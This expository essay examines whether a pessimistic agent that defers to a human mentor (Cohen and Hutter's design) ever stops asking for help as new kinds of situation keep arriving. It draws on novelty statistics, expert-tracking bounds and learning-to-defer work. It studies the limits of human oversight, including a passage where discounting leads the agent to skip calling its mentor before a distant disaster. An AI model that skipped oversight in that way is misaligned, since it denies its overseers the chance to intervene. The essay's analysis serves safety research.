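An agent can stop asking for help if new kinds of situation stop arriving, or if it learns enough from the old kinds to handle new ones alone. Cohen and Hutter proved that the probability of a query tends to zero, assuming the agent's hypothesis class contains the true environment. If the class doesn't contain it, the agent may need its mentor again whenever a new kind of situation arrives.

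### Counting the questions

Suppose K(T) kinds of situation have appeared by step T, and the agent needs m answers about each kind before it can act alone. By then it has asked m × K(T) questions. With m = 10, the total depends heavily on how K grows:

| Growth in kinds | Kinds after 1 million steps | Questions | Share of steps | Share after 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
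| √T | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| One new kind per 100 steps | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10% | 10% |

In the first case, the agent eventually stops asking. With √T kinds, it never stops, but it asks less and less often. Near step one million, a new kind arrives only about once in 2,000 steps. With one new kind per 100 steps, the agent asks on 10% of steps forever.

### How quickly new things appear

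Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, counted how often something new appeared in several large records of human activity. In each one, the number of different items grew roughly as a power of the record's length, with an exponent below 1. This pattern is called Heaps' law. The last column below applies each exponent to a million steps and leaves out a constant factor:

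| Record | What counts as new | Exponent | Kinds after 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg texts | A word | 0.45 | 500 |
| Last.fm listening | An artist | 0.56 | 2,300 |
| Last.fm listening | A song | 0.68 | 12,000 |
| Wikipedia edits | A page new to that editor | 0.77 | 42,000 |
| del.icio.us bookmarks | A tag | 0.78 | 48,000 |

The √T case is therefore realistic, but sublinear growth can still be fast. An agent that met new kinds at the del.icio.us rate would ask about 480,000 questions in its first million steps. An agent that met one new kind every 100 steps would have asked fewer questions in total until about step 1.2 billion. The exponent also depends on what counts as a kind, as the two Last.fm rows show.

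To explain these patterns, Tria and colleagues use an urn of colored balls in which one novelty makes others possible. Each drawn ball goes back with ρ extra copies. If its color has never come up, ν + 1 balls of colors not yet in the urn go in too. The number of distinct colors drawn grows with the number of draws, T, as T^(ν/ρ) when ν is smaller than ρ, and in proportion to T when ν is larger. With ρ = 8, for example, ν = 5 gives T^0.625, while ν = 10 gives a new color about every 5.5 draws.

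A depot could behave either way. A new motor may bring a new charger, new spare parts and new faults, each of which leads to further changes. If each novelty leads to enough others, the arrival rate never falls.

A short record may not show whether new kinds of situation will eventually run out. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws* (2018) considers an urn with a fixed number of colors. At first almost every draw is a new color, and the number of different colors drawn levels off only much later. With a million colors and ρ = 1, the first 10,000 draws would produce about 9,900 different colors, so the urn would look as if its supply of new colors were unlimited.

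These records come from people choosing words, songs and web pages, so the exponents may not apply to a robot. A cautious robot that keeps to familiar routes would probably meet fewer new things than a curious person.

### A rule for the changes can be a hypothesis

A world can change without violating realizability. Cohen and Hutter's world-models can use the whole history, so one of them could be "the depot changes the motor every Monday". Another could be "each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a new type of motor, and one type in ten is bad". The second model can give exactly the right probabilities for future types without listing them.

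If such a model is true and has some prior weight, Ebtekar and Cohen's bound implies that the agent will make only a finite expected number of safety deferrals, even if it meets new types forever. In the accounting above, m falls toward zero because the agent has learned what to expect from new types in general.

Their safety guarantee weakens for a similar reason. If L, the size of the imagined loss, is 1,000 times the minimum, the guarantee covers only the first 36 occurrences of an event. If the event is "the robot starts a type of motor nobody has used before", the robot may start the 37th new type itself. Relying on experience with the first 36 is sensible if the new type resembles them, but could be disastrous if it is the first dangerous one. To cover 10,000 new types, L would have to be about 1.8 million times the minimum, and the limit on safety deferrals would rise in proportion.

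### What it costs to track changes

An agent with only a few models can track changes by switching among them. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) credits Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth with the first study of forecasting when the best forecaster changes over time. Their method, Fixed Share, takes a small fraction α of each forecaster's weight after every update and divides it among the others. This amounts to a Bayesian hypothesis that the best forecaster changes with probability α at each step.

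Suppose there are k forecasters and T steps, and the best forecaster changes S − 1 times, which divides the steps into S stretches. If α equals the true frequency of switches, the extra log-loss compared with the best choice for every stretch is at most

log₂ k + (S − 1) × log₂(k − 1) + (T − 1) × H(α)

The first two terms are the cost of identifying the forecasters, and H(α) is the average number of bits per step needed to record when the switches happen. For the delivery robot's three motor models over a million runs, this gives:

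| Stretches | Extra log-loss, at most | Per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 bits | almost none |
| 1,000 | 12,400 bits | 0.012 bits |
| 10,000 | 90,800 bits | 0.091 bits |

For more general losses, *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) gives Herbster and Warmuth's regret bound as roughly √(S × T × log(kT/S)), and notes that no algorithm can improve on it in general. If the best forecaster changes about √T times in T steps, the bound on average regret per step shrinks as the run gets longer, but cutting it about tenfold takes a run 10,000 times as long. If the best forecaster changes once per 100 steps, the bound on average regret doesn't shrink.

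Tracking would help the robot react sooner to failures. Under Fixed Share with α = 0.001, the model with a failure chance of 0.1 keeps a weight of about 0.5% through the 500 safe runs and becomes the most heavily weighted model after two failures in quick succession, compared with 22 under ordinary Bayesian updating. But even this model underestimates the new motor's chance of failure, so the robot keeps using the motor. Fixed Share can't correct this because it only shifts weight among models the robot already has.

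Even a much larger class of models may not contain a correct rule for the changes, for instance if another learner makes them in response to the robot or if the rule takes too much computation. In a small class, a new stretch may follow none of the models.

### Why confidence about the whole future grows slowly

Even if the agent's model class contains a true model, the agent may take an extremely long time to become confident that nothing will ever go wrong. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that under a universal prior, this confidence can grow more slowly than any computable function.

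As a simplified example, suppose an agent assigns 99% probability to "rewards stay good forever" and divides the other 1% among hypotheses in which rewards collapse at step 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The hypothesis with a collapse at step 10^j gets 1%/(j(j + 1)). No observation can refute a hypothesis before its collapse is due. If rewards stay good, the agent's probability of a future collapse is about 0.14% just after step one million and still about 0.08% just after step one trillion.

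A universal prior includes far more of these hypotheses, because a short program can compute a very large number. However long the agent has been running, some later step number is still fairly simple to specify, so the hypothesis of a collapse at that step keeps a noticeable weight.

The same agent can be very confident about the near future. Just after step one million, the next possible collapse in the simplified prior is nine million steps away, so the agent has no doubt about the next thousand steps. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a similar result for a universal prior. When a deterministic program generates the sequence, the doubt about the next observation at step t is below 1/t at all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

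Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if true rewards are never negative, the agent's doubts about the reward s steps ahead, added up over its whole lifetime, have an expected total of at most

s × ln(1/w_μ)

If the true environment's prior weight w_μ is 0.01, the limit is about 4.6 for the next reward and 460 for the reward 100 steps ahead. Discounting makes the agent's predicted value depend mostly on near rewards, and summing these limits with the discount weights gives the finite bound on safety deferrals. The bound therefore doesn't require the agent to become sure that it will always be safe.

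The disadvantage is that the agent may ignore distant dangers. With γ = 0.99 and L = 99, suppose the agent expects a reward of 1 at each step until an unavoidable disaster s steps away. The predicted value is 1 − 100 × 0.99^s, which falls to −1 only when the disaster is within 389 steps. At 1,000 steps the value is still about 0.996, so the agent doesn't call its mentor, who might have known a way out.

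Short horizons also help less when novelty is frequent. If new kinds arrive at random, about once per 100 steps, there is always a 63% chance of meeting one within the next 100 steps. If the agent instead meets about √T kinds by step T, that chance is about 5% near step one million. When new kinds keep arriving at the constant rate, the agent can be confident about the near future only if it has learned that they are usually harmless.

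### When the mentor doesn't know either

An agent that asks for help assumes that the mentor knows something it doesn't. When a new motor arrives, the mentor has no more experience with it than the robot does, even if she has driven the usual corridor for years.

Cohen and Hutter point out that a sequence of actions that leads to disaster may be so complex that a mentor would never carry it out, even if she didn't recognize the danger. That complexity is reassuring in familiar surroundings, where the easy mistakes are well known, but less so with a new machine, where the dangerous action might be as simple as switching it on.

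Even a very careful mentor may eventually cause an irreversible disaster if new kinds of situation keep arriving. Suppose she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one with each new kind. Her chance of avoiding disaster is then 99% over 100 kinds, 90% over 1,000 and 37% over 10,000. The pessimistic agent's guarantee would still hold, because it covers only disasters that the agent causes.

A person can read the manual, call the manufacturer or test the motor on a bench, which the robot may be unable to do. But these steps take time, and Cohen and Hutter's agent assumes that its mentor chooses an action immediately.

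### When the mentor is busy

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a system that either accepts a language model's answer or sends the question to human experts, who may have a queue. Each question in the queue delays later ones, and when the queue is full, the system can't defer at all. They prove that the best rule is to defer when

probability that the answer is right < 1 − (cost of deferring now) / (cost of a wrong answer)

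For example, if a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10 and deferring to an expert carries a penalty of 1, the system should defer whenever its answer is less than 90% likely to be right. If a long queue raises the penalty for deferring to 4, the threshold falls to 60%. The total penalty for waiting can rise quickly as the queue grows. If an expert has a 50% chance of finishing one question per round and each waiting question adds a penalty of 1 per round, the total penalty for clearing the queue is 110 on average for 10 questions and 420 for 20.

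Their system must learn how reliable the model is at each confidence level, but it finds out whether an answer was right only when it defers to an expert. If it trusts a confidence level too soon, it stops receiving the feedback that could correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a pessimistic estimate of reliability, which makes the system defer more while evidence is scarce. In a test on 50,000 medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts answered every question before the next round, but it was essential for low regret when they were slower.

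The theory assumes that experts are always right, that questions are independent draws from one distribution, and that the number of confidence levels is fixed. New kinds of question would violate at least the second assumption. Suppose the model is usually right when it is confident, but then a new kind of question arrives on which it is confident and wrong. The system already accepts confident answers, so it accepts these too and gets no feedback about the error.

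A mentor's answers can also get worse as her workload increases. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human performance as a function of cumulative workload and sets lower and upper limits on the work people receive. In the experiments in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), an expert drifts between perfect accuracy and random guessing, and the experts' availability changes. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most deferral methods learn their rules in advance from recorded data, and it is the first work to learn different agents' expertise during operation under long-run limits on each agent's workload.

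Suppose one mentor in the depot supervises 20 robots and can answer one question per step. If each robot asks on 10% of steps, she receives an average of two questions per step and the queue grows without limit. If each robot instead meets √T kinds of situation in T steps, she receives only about one question every ten steps near step one million. But Tria and colleagues found that related novelties cluster in time, so bursts of questions could overwhelm her even if the average rate is low.

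### Is an agent that never stops asking still useful?

An agent that asks on 1% or even 10% of steps still chooses most of its actions itself. Continuing to ask indefinitely also makes sense where new kinds of situation keep arriving, because an agent that stops asking assumes that the next new kind will resemble the earlier ones.

Cohen and Hutter are fairly optimistic about how useful a pessimistic agent can be. They informally suggest predicting how much a 99% pessimistic agent would outperform a person by considering how often people miss patterns that their own observations make 99% likely to be real. They tentatively answer "very often".

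In his forum post on the agent, Cohen is more doubtful about the much higher levels of β that the safety theorem may require. He expects greater pessimism to make the agent less likely to exceed human performance, and says that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become particularly superhuman. He also worries that any practical approximation might lose the safety results. A commenter adds that such an agent won't take extreme action even in extreme circumstances, so in an emergency that requires something nobody has ever done, it would have to wait for its mentor.

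Three years later, Cohen (2023) was more confident, concluding that the thesis *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* shows the "viability of pessimism" as a path to safe artificial agents. The thesis presents two idealized agents and a faster method for estimating uncertainty. The faster method doesn't reduce the number of questions an agent has to ask about new kinds of situation.

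The extra pessimism may cost less than it seems for patterns that the agent can observe. Starting from even odds, an agent needs about 6.6 bits of evidence to become 99% sure of a pattern and about 20 bits to become 99.9999% sure. That is only three times as much. If m rises in proportion, from 10 to 30, the agent asks on 3% of the first million steps with √T kinds, and on 30% with one new kind per 100 steps. (These figures are an original illustration.)

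If nobody has tried an action, no amount of watching can refute a model in which the first attempt ends in disaster. A sufficiently pessimistic agent can therefore become very good at work its mentor has already shown it, such as deliveries, but it is poorly suited to work that is mostly new. If an agent that designs motors met a new kind of situation every five steps and needed ten answers about each, it would have two questions for every step, so its mentor would have to choose every action.
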